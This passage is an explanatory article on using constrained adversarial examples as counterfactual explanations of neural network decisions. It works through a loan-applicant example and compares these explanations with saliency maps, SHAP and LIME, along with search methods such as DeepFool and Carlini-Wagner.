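# Constrained adversarial examples as explanations of individual neural network decisions

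## Adversarial examples, counterfactuals and saliency maps

A constrained adversarial example explains a single decision by a machine learning model, usually a neural network. To make one, a person takes the input that led to the decision and searches for a small change that would have led to a different decision, under rules about which changes are valid or permitted. Comparing the changed input with the original shows what would have had to be different. The search method comes from research on attacks, in which people look for tiny changes that make a model err, and the rules come from the subject the model deals with.

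Bank lending is the usual illustration. Suppose a 28-year-old woman with two children applies for a loan. She earns £30,000 a year and has £4,000 in her account. A neural network that the bank trained on past customers' records rates her as too likely to default, so the bank turns her down. She would like to know why, but nobody at the bank can find the answer by looking inside the network, because it contains a great many numbers that only mean anything in combination.

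### Scores, boundaries and gradients

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into classes. The bank's classifier takes a list of numbers, x = (income, savings, age, children), and returns a score f(x) between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that this customer will repay. The bank also picks a threshold, say 0.5, and approves anyone who scores at or above it. The applicant scores 0.41. (A classifier with many classes, like one that names the animal in a photograph, returns a score for each class, and the highest score decides.)

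Every possible customer is a point in a space with one axis per feature. The decision boundary is the set of points where the model's output switches from one class to another. For the bank, these are the points where f(x) = 0.5. The applicant is on the wrong side of the boundary and, in geometric terms, wants to know where it is relative to her.

The gradient gives a first answer. Written ∇f(x), it lists how fast the score rises as each feature rises while the others stay put. Neural networks make this cheap to compute, since training depends on gradients anyway. In training, the data stay fixed and the network's internal weights move. Here the weights stay fixed and the input moves. With some invented figures, and pretending for a moment that each slope stays the same however far one goes, the applicant's position looks like this:

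| Feature | Her value | Change in score | Value that alone would bring her to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £30,000 | +0.006 per £1,000 | £45,000 |
| Savings | £4,000 | +0.010 per £1,000 | £13,000 |
| Age | 28 | +0.004 per year | 50½ |
| Children | 2 | −0.030 per child | −1 |

A combination of changes can also cross the threshold, such as an income of £40,000 with savings of £7,000. In a real network, the slopes change from place to place, so a search takes a small step in the direction of the gradient, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats until the score crosses the threshold. Each step replaces x with x + η∇f(x), where η is a small number that sets the length of the step.

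The last row of the table is nonsense, but nothing in the arithmetic rules it out, because the function f handles −1 like any other number.

### From attack to explanation

The search began in image recognition. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that a trained network classified correctly and adjusted the pixels to maximise the network's error. They found that changes too small for a person to see could make the network mislabel a photograph. They called the results adversarial examples, meaning inputs changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) recount in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the same altered image often fooled other networks. These included networks with a different design or a different sample of training data, so the problem was not limited to one badly trained model.

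Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simple explanation for why invisible changes can have such a large effect. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average size m. If every input shifts by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the score, the sum rises by εmn. The total change therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε. The loan applicant has four inputs, while a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, so with the same ε and m the photograph's score moves more than 37,000 times as far. Neural networks are more complicated than weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the same reasoning to apply.

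For several years, most people who ran such searches wanted to break or defend models. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed using the same kind of search to explain automated decisions to the people affected, in the context of European data protection law. They wanted an explanation to help a person understand the decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and they argued that none of this requires an account of the model's internal logic. Even a small network that they trained to predict law students' grades from three features had 941 weights. It is enough to tell a loan applicant that the bank refused her because her income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan if her income had been £45,000.

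That statement describes a counterfactual, a changed version of an input that gets a different output and is offered as an explanation of the original output. Wachter and colleagues borrowed the idea from philosophers, who analyse "if things had been otherwise" by considering the closest possible world in which they were. Ideally, then, the changed input differs as little as possible from the original. But Wachter and colleagues thought a few different counterfactuals often help a person more than the single nearest one. For example, an applicant who can't raise her income might be able to save more.

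They also saw that methods for finding adversarial examples already computed changes of this sort efficiently, even for very large networks. (Whether this makes an adversarial example the same thing as a counterfactual is much harder to settle for images.) In their view, the attack literature lacked a suitable measure of distance. Most attacks make small changes to many variables. This works for fooling an image classifier, but the applicant can do little with a letter that lists half-percent changes to forty details of her life.

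*Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples* (Moore, Hammerla and Watkins, 2019) introduced CADEX, a method that follows the gradient with respect to the input until the model's output flips, as an attack would, but keeps the search within constraints written by a domain expert. The paper's running example is a bank that has rejected a customer who wants a reason, but would rather not reveal how it scores people. An unconstrained search may well report that the customer would have got the loan if she were younger or had one child fewer, which a bank would not want to tell her. The expert can therefore specify that age may only increase. Other constraints keep counts whole, keep a customer in exactly one employment category at a time, and set a hard limit on how many features may change.

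Moore and colleagues considered having the bank show the applicant the details of the most similar customer who did get a loan. The bank could only choose from the customers in its files, which may contain nobody very like her, and sharing another customer's details may be illegal.

A constrained adversarial example, then, is a counterfactual found by an adversarial search that must also obey stated rules about valid or permitted changes.

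### Explaining one decision

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguish global interpretability, which means knowing what patterns a model follows in general, from local interpretability, which means knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as the rejection of a loan application. A local explanation covers a single decision and does not describe the whole model.

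Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) pointed out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a feature can matter a great deal across all customers and hardly at all for a particular one, or the reverse. The applicant also cannot conclude that her age played no part because the counterfactual left it unchanged. Wachter and colleagues made this point about race. A counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant.

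How little a local explanation can reveal about the rest of a model is now a matter of proof. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, treat a local explanation as the output of a procedure that receives two things, a function f and one point x₀. They then ask whether someone who already knows the decision at x₀ can use the explanation to narrow down how the model might classify a random sample of other inputs. For counterfactuals, if all one knows about the model is that its score is differentiable (it has a gradient everywhere), the answer is no. The applicant who learns that £45,000 would have got her the loan can't infer from this alone that £46,000 would have. It almost certainly would, but her confidence comes from what she assumes about banks and their models. Once there is a known limit on how fast the score can change, counterfactuals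 do become informative in this sense. (If she also knew that hers was the nearest approval of all, she could at least conclude that every nearer version of herself would have been refused. Practical searches don't usually come with that guarantee.)

The main alternative is the saliency map, which scores each input feature or pixel by how much it mattered to the output. It is also a local explanation, and its simplest version uses the same gradient that the search follows. For the applicant, this map is the "change in score" column of the table. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced the version for photographs in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They took the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel, dropped the signs, kept the largest of the three colour values at each position, and displayed the result as an image whose bright spots mark the pixels where a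 small change would affect the score most. Other methods compute their scores differently. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. SHAP, which is based on game theory, takes the difference between this applicant's score and the average score and divides it among the features.

A saliency map describes the slope of the network's output at the original input. A counterfactual is a changed input, so unlike a saliency map, it has to be checked for whether it could occur in real data.

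### Near, and possible

Photographs show the difficulty best, because they take up a vanishingly small part of the space of possible images. A computer stores a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values. The number of possible images of this size is therefore 256 to the power of 150,528, which has more than 362,000 digits, and almost all of these images look like coloured static.

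Researchers call the small part of the space of possible inputs near which real data lie the data manifold. In mathematics, a manifold is a smooth surface that may curve through a space with many more dimensions than its own. This description fits photographs in at least one respect, because each has close neighbours that are also photographs. Slightly brightening a photograph or raising its contrast moves it along the surface, while adding separate random noise to every pixel moves it off.

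Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated how many dimensions the surface has from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. For ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they got between 26 and 43, compared with the 150,528 numbers in each image. These estimates are uncertain because the method relies on assumptions about how images are distributed that nobody can check on real photographs, though it gave roughly the right answer on artificial images the team built from at most ten free variables. Pope and colleagues also acknowledge that the manifold hypothesis is controversial. Still, even if the estimates were a hundred times too low, the surface would have far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

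Loan data have the same structure on a smaller scale, because features are correlated. In an example from *P²CE* (Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2026), few people in their twenties have large investments. A counterfactual should not require an applicant to become one of them, because that combination hardly ever occurs, even though each value is legal by itself.

A counterfactual should change the input only slightly, and the changed input should be possible. A large change explains little, and nobody could act on it. For example, telling a rejected loan applicant that a 50-year-old millionaire would have been approved says little about why the applicant was rejected. The second requirement rules out impossible values, such as a negative number of children, impossible changes, such as growing younger, and combinations of features that real customers don't have. Wachter and colleagues thought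 this requirement at least as important as the first, and they doubted that counterfactuals could reliably explain decisions about images until someone found a better way to describe the distribution of real images.

The two demands can conflict. The decision boundary runs through the whole space, including regions where the bank has never had a customer and nobody has tested the network's scores. If the boundary is closest to the applicant in such a region, a search that only minimises distance will go there. Oliveira and colleagues illustrate this with a two-feature drawing, where the nearest point that gets the other decision lies outside the data and the nearest such point inside the data is further from the starting point.

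That is bound to happen to some extent with any rule. A rule removes candidates, so the nearest one left can't be nearer than the nearest one before. Forbidding a change in the number of children makes no difference to the applicant, because she has better ways to get the loan. But if the rules cap her income at what her job pays and her savings at what she could put aside in a year, the nearest approval may be a long way off, or there may not be one.

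## Choosing between a saliency map and a changed input

A saliency map suits someone who asks which features a decision depended on, while a counterfactual suits someone who asks what would have led to a different decision. People respond to these two questions differently, even though they sound alike. *Imaginative Thought* (Byrne, 2026) describes an experiment about a friend who can win chocolates by multiplying two numbers in her head within 30 seconds. She picks one of two sealed envelopes, gets the hard sum instead of the easy one, and fails. When participants completed the sentence "it wouldn't have happened if", they tended to write that she should have picked the other envelope. When they completed "it happened because", they mentioned things like the time limit or the lack of pen and paper as often as anything she could control.

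Both kinds of answer were true. Similarly, a bank's model may have lowered an applicant's score mainly because of her age, even though the easiest way for her to get the loan is to save more.

A saliency map that highlights the mouth in a photograph doesn't show whether the model is reacting to the smile, the teeth or the lipstick. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that counterfactuals complement such maps because they show which kinds of change the model reacts to most. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that sorts faces into smiling and not smiling. One counterfactual makes a watermark on the photograph more opaque and leaves the mouth unchanged. This suggests that the model has learned a shortcut, a feature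 that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means.

### How a map gets its numbers

A gradient map's slopes describe only the effects of very small changes to the input. A feature can have a slope of zero even if a larger change to it would greatly affect the network's output.

LIME covers a wider area around the input. In the version that Moore and colleagues describe, it makes altered copies of the input by setting some features, or some patches of a photograph, to zero. It then fits a linear model, counting copies close to the original more heavily. A penalty keeps many of the model's weights at zero, so the explanation, which consists of the remaining weights, is short enough to read.

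SHAP divides the score among the features by a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Start with none of the applicant's features known, reveal them one at a time, and note how far the score moves each time. A feature's SHAP value is its average effect over all possible orders:

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S runs over every group of features that leaves out feature j, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before j. A feature that never affects the score gets zero.

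v(S) is difficult because a network can't run on an applicant with missing features. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) defines v(S) as the model's average output over people who share the known features. According to the SHAP documentation, KernelExplainer, the general-purpose version of the software, uses a cruder method that fills in the missing features with values from a background set of other customers.

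SHAP can create a 22-year-old customer with the savings of a 60-year-old. *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026) makes a similar criticism of LIME, which changes features independently of each other. Many of the altered copies LIME creates therefore resemble no real data, and the fitted weights can reflect how the model behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained on. So unrealistic inputs are a problem for SHAP and LIME as well as for counterfactuals. A customer can see the problem when a counterfactual gives her minus one child, but she never sees the unrealistic customers used to calculate a SHAP value.

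### An applicant with two ways to get the loan

Suppose a bank's model approves anyone who has either enough income or enough savings. Write x₁ for an applicant's income and x₂ for her savings, each as a fraction of what the bank requires. The score is max(x₁, x₂), the larger of the two, and the bank approves a score of at least 1. The applicant is at (0.5, 0.4), so she scores 0.5. (A neural network can compute this score exactly, since max(x₁, x₂) equals x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂), and networks very commonly use max(0, ·) as a building block.)

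Her income is the larger of the two numbers. If it rises slightly, the score rises by the same amount, but if her savings rise slightly, the score doesn't change. The gradient is therefore (1, 0), and a gradient map shows only income. Yet she would also get the loan if she raised her savings by 0.6.

| Explanation | Income (x₁) | Savings (x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 1 | 0 |
| SHAP, against a customer at (0, 0) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
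| SHAP, against a customer at (0.45, 0.3) | 0.05 | 0 |
| SHAP, against a customer at (1, 1) | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Nearest counterfactual | raise by 0.5 | no change |
| Another counterfactual | no change | raise by 0.6 |

SHAP averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which income and savings can be revealed. Against a customer at (0, 0), revealing income first raises the score from 0 to 0.5, and savings then add nothing. Revealing savings first raises the score to 0.4, and income then adds 0.1. The averages are 0.3 for income and 0.2 for savings. So SHAP can give savings some credit where the gradient gives none, but the amount depends on the background customers, and against a customer at (0.45, 0.3) savings get zero. LIME's values also vary, depending on how it weights four copies of the input: one with both features kept, two with one feature set to zero, and one with both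 set to zero. Equal weights again give 0.3 and 0.2. As the weight on the copy with both features at zero shrinks, the values approach 0.1 for income and 0 for savings.

The applicant can't learn from any of these scores how much she needs to save. She can learn this from the counterfactuals, but each one proves only that one route to approval exists and is no evidence about the others. For example, the nearest one shows that more income would be enough and leaves her savings unchanged, so she might wrongly conclude that savings don't matter to this bank.

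Several counterfactuals would help her, if the search can find them. A search that follows the gradient from (0.5, 0.4) changes only income, because the slope for savings is zero until savings pass 0.5. A gradient map misses savings for the same reason. If income is frozen, the search never leaves its starting point. It would have to start somewhere else or take a large jump.

### Features with a SHAP value of zero

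Moore and colleagues compared SHAP with CADEX, their method for generating counterfactuals, on 1,000 German loan applications. CADEX uses the size of the gradients to pick which features to change. The researchers trained a network with one hidden layer of 15 units and used CADEX to look for ten counterfactuals per applicant. In over 93% of cases, at least one of the changed features had a SHAP value of zero. They concluded that CADEX finds meaningful features that SHAP fails to detect.

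The comparison supports much less than that. Moore and colleagues let each counterfactual change 5, 7 or 10 columns of the data, and they counted a counterfactual if even one of those columns had a SHAP value of zero. If zeros fell on columns at random, about 23% of all columns would need a zero for 93% of the ten-column counterfactuals to include one. With five columns, about 41% would need a zero. Moore and colleagues also produced their ten counterfactuals by skipping the columns with the steepest gradients, from none for the first counterfactual to nine for the last. Most of the counterfactuals therefore avoid some of the columns the model reacts to most strongly, and SHAP probably gives many of those columns high values.

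The zeros are suspicious. SHAP averages a feature's effect over many groups of features and, here, over hundreds of background customers. A feature the network uses would get exactly zero only if its positive and negative effects cancelled out. That can happen in a toy example with one background customer, but it should be rare in a network trained on real loans.

There is a much simpler explanation in the software. KernelExplainer, which Moore and colleagues used, can select features with a lasso, a type of regression that sets the weights of weak features to exactly zero. On the "auto" setting, it uses the lasso whenever it has tried less than 20% of the possible groups of features. There are 2ⁿ possible groups for n columns, and unless the user chooses a number, KernelExplainer tries 2,048 groups plus two for each column. That covers about 25% of the groups with 13 columns but only about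 13% with 14, so the lasso is used with 14 or more columns. The loan data have more than 14 because every category of every attribute gets its own column.

"Auto" was the default for years. A tutorial for Contextual AI, a software library for explaining models, includes a warning from a version of SHAP before 0.29, which confirms that SHAP then selected features in this conditional way. Moore and colleagues don't report which setting they used. Unless they changed it, most of their zeros probably mark features whose values were small and that the lasso dropped. Rerunning the comparison with feature selection switched off would show whether this is true.

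Since version 0.47, KernelExplainer has kept only the top ten features by default. In a table with 60 columns, at least 50 therefore get a zero, even if the model uses them.

The 93% also isn't evidence against saliency maps in general. CADEX changes features by following their gradients, so a plain gradient map would have given most of the changed features a score. A feature can still have a true SHAP value of zero when changing it would be enough to get the loan, as in the table above, but this experiment doesn't show how often that happens with real lending models.

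### Maps made from adversarial perturbations

Some methods run an adversarial search and turn the result into a saliency map. Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues (2021), in *FIMAP*, trained a second network to output the smallest change that would flip any given input's classification. They treated each feature's share of that change as its importance. When the decision boundary is flat, the shortest path to it is perpendicular, which is also the direction given by a linear model's weights. On a toy dataset of points in two crescents, their results were nearly identical to LIME's for the vast majority of points.

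But the boundary in the max(x₁, x₂) example has a corner, where the side at an income of 1 meets the side at savings of 1. The shortest path from (0.5, 0.4) to the boundary goes to the income side, so the change in savings is zero, as it was in the saliency map. The applicant does at least learn how much more income she needs.

*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) takes a finished counterfactual and divides the change in score among the features that changed. The loan applicant who started at 0.41 could reach 0.5 with an income of £40,000 and savings of £7,000. The extra income adds 0.06 to her score and the extra savings add 0.03. The division is this simple only because the slopes in that example are constant. When features interact, Aumann-SHAP cuts each change into small steps and applies Shapley's rule to the steps.

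For images, an early method came from Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi in 2017. As Shoshan and Ratner (2018) describe it in *Regularized adversarial examples for model interpretability*, it fades parts of an image into a "deleted" version, such as a blurred copy, and searches for a small, smooth mask that affects the classifier's output. The mask then serves as the saliency map. Shoshan and Ratner worked with mammograms, where a dark or blurred patch doesn't necessarily mean that nothing is there. They therefore dropped the deleted version and let the search give pixels any valid value. Their search minimises

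E = (score for "malignant") + α × (area changed) + β × (raggedness of that area)

where α and β set how much the size and shape of the area count. After this search, they keep only the pixels that changed by more than a small threshold. A second search, confined to those pixels, then lowers the score as far as it can.

Their classifier had learned from whole-image labels, without lesion locations. On a validation set of about 2,000 images, the areas their method marked overlapped with known lesions more often than those marked by Fong and Vedaldi's method. Their method also did better on a measure of explanation quality that they had devised, but this is weak evidence because the search minimises a smoothed version of the same measure. The changes inside the marked areas look like noise, so a radiologist can see where the classifier is sensitive but not what it identifies as a tumour.

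At least those changes demonstrably lower the classifier's score. Some popular maps depend much less on the model. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, hardly changed and still showed sharp outlines of the object. A map that looks the same after the weights are randomized can't explain what the model learned. Counterfactuals can't fail in this way, because anyone can run the model on the changed input and check the output.

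### What people can do with each

Researchers often test whether explanations help by showing people a model's decisions with explanations, then asking them to predict its decisions on new cases. In the studies of this kind that Byrne reviews, counterfactuals improved people's predictions compared with no explanation, but causal explanations ("because your income was low") improved them just as much. People still tended to rate the counterfactuals as more helpful. A causal sentence isn't a saliency map, but these results suggest that any study that only collects ratings may misjudge how much an explanation helps.

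Counterfactuals can also be persuasive. When an AI system recommended the opposite of what people had chosen in a well-known decision problem, between a fifth and a quarter of them switched. When it added that the alternative would have turned out worse in earlier cases, between a third and nearly half did. The corresponding causal explanation had no such effect. (These counterfactuals concerned the outcomes of past choices rather than the features of an input, so the result may not carry over to loan letters.)

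*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which 1,150 participants, recruited online, studied an image classifier's decisions and then tried to predict new ones. Uninformative explanations made their predictions worse. This makes Adebayo's result more troubling, because a map that has little to do with the model may leave people worse off than having no map.

Even saliency maps that do depend on the model have performed modestly in user studies. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, summarise earlier studies in which maps helped people judge a model's decisions no better than the nearest training examples did. *Comparables XAI* (2026) cites studies in which examples outperformed feature scores, and attributes this to how intuitive examples are. Using examples is awkward for a bank, because they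 are other customers' cases.

*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) also found little benefit from saliency maps, in a clinical study of software that recognises genetic syndromes from faces. Participants who saw explanations improved no more than those who saw only the software's predictions, and they gave the maps low usefulness ratings. The study contrasts this with earlier work by Mertes and colleagues, who found counterfactual images significantly more useful than saliency maps for classifying pneumonia, a considerably simpler task.

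The best recent evidence in favour of feature scores comes from *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 39 nurses and physicians from two American hospital systems reviewed five synthetic patients whom a neural network rated as likely to die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For each patient, the clinicians saw feature scores, a counterfactual and an if-then rule. On a scale from −2 to 2, they agreed more strongly that the feature scores had improved their understanding of the model (0.74, against 0.55 for counterfactuals) and their trust in it (0.54 against 0.37). They also revised their own rankings of the patient's most important features more after seeing the scores.

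The understanding and trust results are self-reports, and the differences are small. The comparison also somewhat favoured the feature scores, because their display included the five highest-scoring features plus any others that the counterfactual or the rule used. Still, the preference makes sense for this job, because a doctor with a deteriorating patient wants to know what raised the alarm and already knows that a lower heart rate would be better. One of the counterfactuals lowered the predicted risk partly by reducing the oxygen the patient was receiving, a change that describes a healthier patient but would be terrible treatment advice.

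A rejected loan applicant is in a different position, because she can increase her savings, and a list of scores won't show her how much she needs for approval. She may also want the scores, for example to find out whether her age counted against her. Of the 39 clinicians, 18 wanted to see several types of explanation together, and 15 of those 18 wanted counterfactuals to be among them.

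## Setting the target, the distance and the search

A bank that wants to give a refused applicant a counterfactual has to decide what score the changed application should reach and how to measure the size of a change. Wachter and colleagues put both choices into one formula, and an optimiser of the kind that trains networks searches for the input that solves it:

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

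Here x is the original applicant, x′ is the changed applicant, y′ is the target score, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the two versions. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises large changes. The weight λ (lambda) sets how heavily a miss is penalised relative to a change.

Because of the maximum over λ, the formula describes the nearest input whose score is exactly y′. If the score of x′ differs from y′ at all, raising λ makes the first term arbitrarily large, so the total stays finite only when the two are equal. A computer can't raise λ to infinity, so Wachter and colleagues solve for x′, raise λ, and solve again until the score is close enough to y′.

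A score close to the target can still fall on the wrong side of a decision threshold. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict diabetes risk in women of Pima heritage and looked for changes that would give each woman a risk score of 0.5. For one woman, a serum insulin level of 154.3 gave a score of 0.51. If her original score was above 0.5, this change would still leave her on the high-risk side.

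The squared penalty is also the same for a score 0.1 above the target as for one 0.1 below it, although a loan applicant wouldn't mind overshooting. DiCE, a widely used method that Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, instead uses a hinge loss, which is zero whenever the score is far enough on the right side of the decision threshold.

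### What the weight does

Suppose a bank considers only savings, x₁, and income, x₂, both in units of £10,000. It computes f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 and approves anyone who scores zero or more. (Many networks compute a raw score like this and then convert it to a probability, with zero becoming 0.5.) An applicant with £10,000 of each is at (1, 1) and scores −3.

We measure distance in a straight line for now. The score rises fastest in the direction of the weights, w = (3, 4), and a step of t times w raises it by t|w|², where |w|² = 3² + 4² = 25. Her score is 3 short, so t = 3/25, and the shortest change that gets her the loan is (0.36, 0.48), or £3,600 more in savings and £4,800 more in income.

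A search with a penalty stops before it gets there. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out where, for a version of Wachter's formula in which λ multiplies the distance. Write δ for the change and m for the missing score (the target minus the current score). The search minimises

(w·δ − m)² + λ|δ|²

Any part of δ at right angles to w adds distance without moving the score, so the best δ is some multiple t of w. Substituting tw for δ gives (t|w|² − m)² + λt²|w|². This is smallest where its derivative with respect to t is zero, which happens when t|w|² − m + λt = 0. So t = m / (λ + |w|²), and the best change is

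δ = m w / (λ + |w|²)

For the applicant, m = 3 and |w|² = 25:

| λ | Change in (x₁, x₂) | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | (0.300, 0.400) | −0.5 |
| 1 | (0.346, 0.462) | −0.115 |
| 0.1 | (0.359, 0.478) | −0.012 |
| approaching 0 | (0.36, 0.48) | approaching 0 |

With λ = 5, the bank would tell her to find another £3,000 in savings and £4,000 in income, but would still refuse her if she did. The score falls short by mλ / (λ + |w|²), which is above zero for every positive λ. One remedy is to aim past the threshold. With the same λ and a target of 0.6, the missing score becomes 3.6 and the search ends at a score of exactly zero. In a real network nobody knows the right overshoot in advance, so the bank should run the model on the final x′ and check the decision.

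(An earlier version of the paper, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2021), prints an "optimal" λ of |w|² / (|w|² − 1), which is supposed to close the gap. It comes from a factor of 1/λ that went missing in the algebra. In this example it would be about 1.04 and would leave the applicant at −0.12.)

Papers attach λ to different terms, so an adjustment that helps the search in one formula can hinder it in another. In Wachter's formula, λ multiplies the penalty for missing the target, so a search that falls short needs a larger λ. If λ multiplies the distance instead, the search needs a smaller one. (The λ of 5 in the table corresponds to 0.2 in Wachter's formula.) DiCE puts the weight on the distance, so *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) started it at 10 and repeatedly divided it by ten until the search found the desired counterfactuals. Pawelczyk and colleagues moved λ to the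 distance but kept Wachter's instruction to increase it until the score reaches the target, which in their formula would pull the counterfactual back towards the original input.

### Borrowing the search from attacks

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) avoided the weight altogether in *DeepFool*. Their attack looks for the smallest change r, in straight-line distance, that makes the classifier's label for x + r differ from its label for x. It pretends that the network is linear around the current point and jumps straight to where the boundary would then be:

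r = −f(x) ∇f(x) / |∇f(x)|²

If the label hasn't changed, it recomputes the gradient and jumps again. At the end it multiplies the whole change by 1.02, because the jumps can converge to a point on the boundary without crossing it. For the loan applicant, the first jump is (0.36, 0.48), the same change that the penalised search approaches as λ goes to zero. The extra 2% takes her score to +0.06.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues don't claim that DeepFool always finds the smallest change, and a curved function with one input shows why it may not. For f(x) = x² − 4, starting at x = 1, the score is −3 and the slope is 2. The first jump adds 1.5 and lands across the boundary at 2.5, so the search stops, although a change of 1 would have been enough. DeepFool still does well on real image classifiers. On one handwritten-digit network, it found somewhat smaller changes than Szegedy's original attack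 and took 110 milliseconds per image instead of more than four seconds.

When there are many classes, DeepFool moves the input towards whichever other class seems nearest. This suits an attacker who only wants an error, but a person asking for an explanation often has a particular alternative in mind. Someone who wants to know why a network labelled a bird a crow rather than a raven learns little from a change that makes the network label it a kite.

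Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, let the user choose the class. Their attack minimises

|δ|² + c · max(gap, −κ)

where the gap is the highest raw score among the other classes minus the raw score of the target class. A negative gap means that the network has switched to the target. The setting κ (kappa) is a safety margin. At κ = 0 the search has no reason to go further once it reaches the boundary, while a larger κ keeps pushing until the target class leads by that much. For a bank, a small margin would mean that rounding her new income to the nearest hundred pounds doesn't cost the applicant the loan.

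Unlike the squared penalty, this one can reach the threshold exactly with a finite weight. If the applicant's two possible classes have scores f and −f, as in Pawelczyk and colleagues' setup, she starts with a gap of 6. For c below 0.12, the best change is cw, which falls short of the threshold. At c = m/|w|² = 0.12, the best change is (0.36, 0.48), which reaches it. The best change stays the same for any larger c, because moving past the boundary would add distance without reducing the penalty.

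In a real network a large c still does harm. Early in the search the penalty outweighs the distance, so the optimiser moves in whatever direction reduces the penalty fastest and may end up further away than necessary. Carlini and Wagner tried a range of values on handwritten digits. When c was below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and when it was above 1 the attack always succeeded but made larger changes. They chose the smallest c that works, which they find by binary search. In 70% of cases the resulting distance was within 5% of the best that any c could give, and in 98% it was within 30%.

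They also compared seven ways of measuring how far the network's output is from the target. The worst was cross-entropy (the standard training loss, based on probabilities), which most earlier papers had used. It produced changes about three times as large as the best measure did. When the network gives one class a probability close to 1, small changes to the image barely affect the probabilities. The average slope of this loss was about one millionth around the original images and about a half near the adversarial examples, so no single c can balance the loss against the distance in both places.

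The same thing can happen with loans. If p is the probability of repayment, its slope with respect to the raw score is p(1 − p). For an applicant with p = 0.41, the slope is about 0.24, which is large enough for the search. For one with p = 0.0001, the slope is only about 0.0001, and a search that works with probabilities will hardly leave its starting point. It's usually better to set the target on the raw score, where the threshold is 0 rather than 0.5.

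The choice of optimiser matters much less. Wachter and colleagues used Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts its step sizes, and found that any optimiser capable of training the network worked about equally well. Carlini and Wagner got equally good results from Adam and two simpler optimisers, though Adam was much faster.

### Starting from more than one place

A search that follows gradients can stop at a point that is better than those around it but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore run the search several times from random values of x′ and keep the best result. Carlini and Wagner start from random points around the original image, no further from it than the closest adversarial example found so far.

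Restarts also help the applicant whose score was max(x₁, x₂), the larger of her income and her savings. A search that began at her actual values, (0.5, 0.4), could change only her income. If the search begins at (0.3, 0.8), where savings are larger, the penalty for missing the target pushes savings up to 1, and the distance term pulls income back to its original 0.5. The result is the other route to the loan, saving 0.6 more. A bank that keeps only the nearest counterfactual will discard this route, since raising her income takes only 0.5. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering the different end points as a set.

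Nothing forces random restarts to end in different places, however. DiCE searches for k counterfactuals, c₁ to c_k, at the same time and rewards them for being unlike each other. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) gives its objective as

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · diversity(c₁, …, c_k)

where yloss measures how far each one misses the target y. The diversity term is a determinant computed from how similar the counterfactuals are to each other, and it is zero if two of them are identical. The cost is a second weight to tune. If λ₂ is too large, the search will spread the counterfactuals out by moving them away from the applicant.

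### What counts as near

All the answers for the applicant at (1, 1) so far assumed straight-line distance. Other definitions of distance give her different advice, even though the model and her application stay the same:

| Distance to minimise | Extra savings | Extra income |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (Euclidean) | £3,600 | £4,800 |
| Largest single change | £4,286 | £4,286 |
| Sum of absolute changes | none | £7,500 |
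| Sum of absolute changes, each divided by the feature's typical spread | £10,000 | none |

Straight-line distance squares each change, so the second £1,000 of extra income adds more to the sum of squares than the first, and spreading the change over both features gives a shorter distance. With the sum of absolute changes, every £1,000 adds the same amount, so the search should change only the feature that raises the score most per pound. That feature is income, with a weight of 4 against 3. She needs a change of 3/4 = 0.75 in x₂ alone.

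The last row is the distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend as a first choice. They divide each absolute change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and add up the results:

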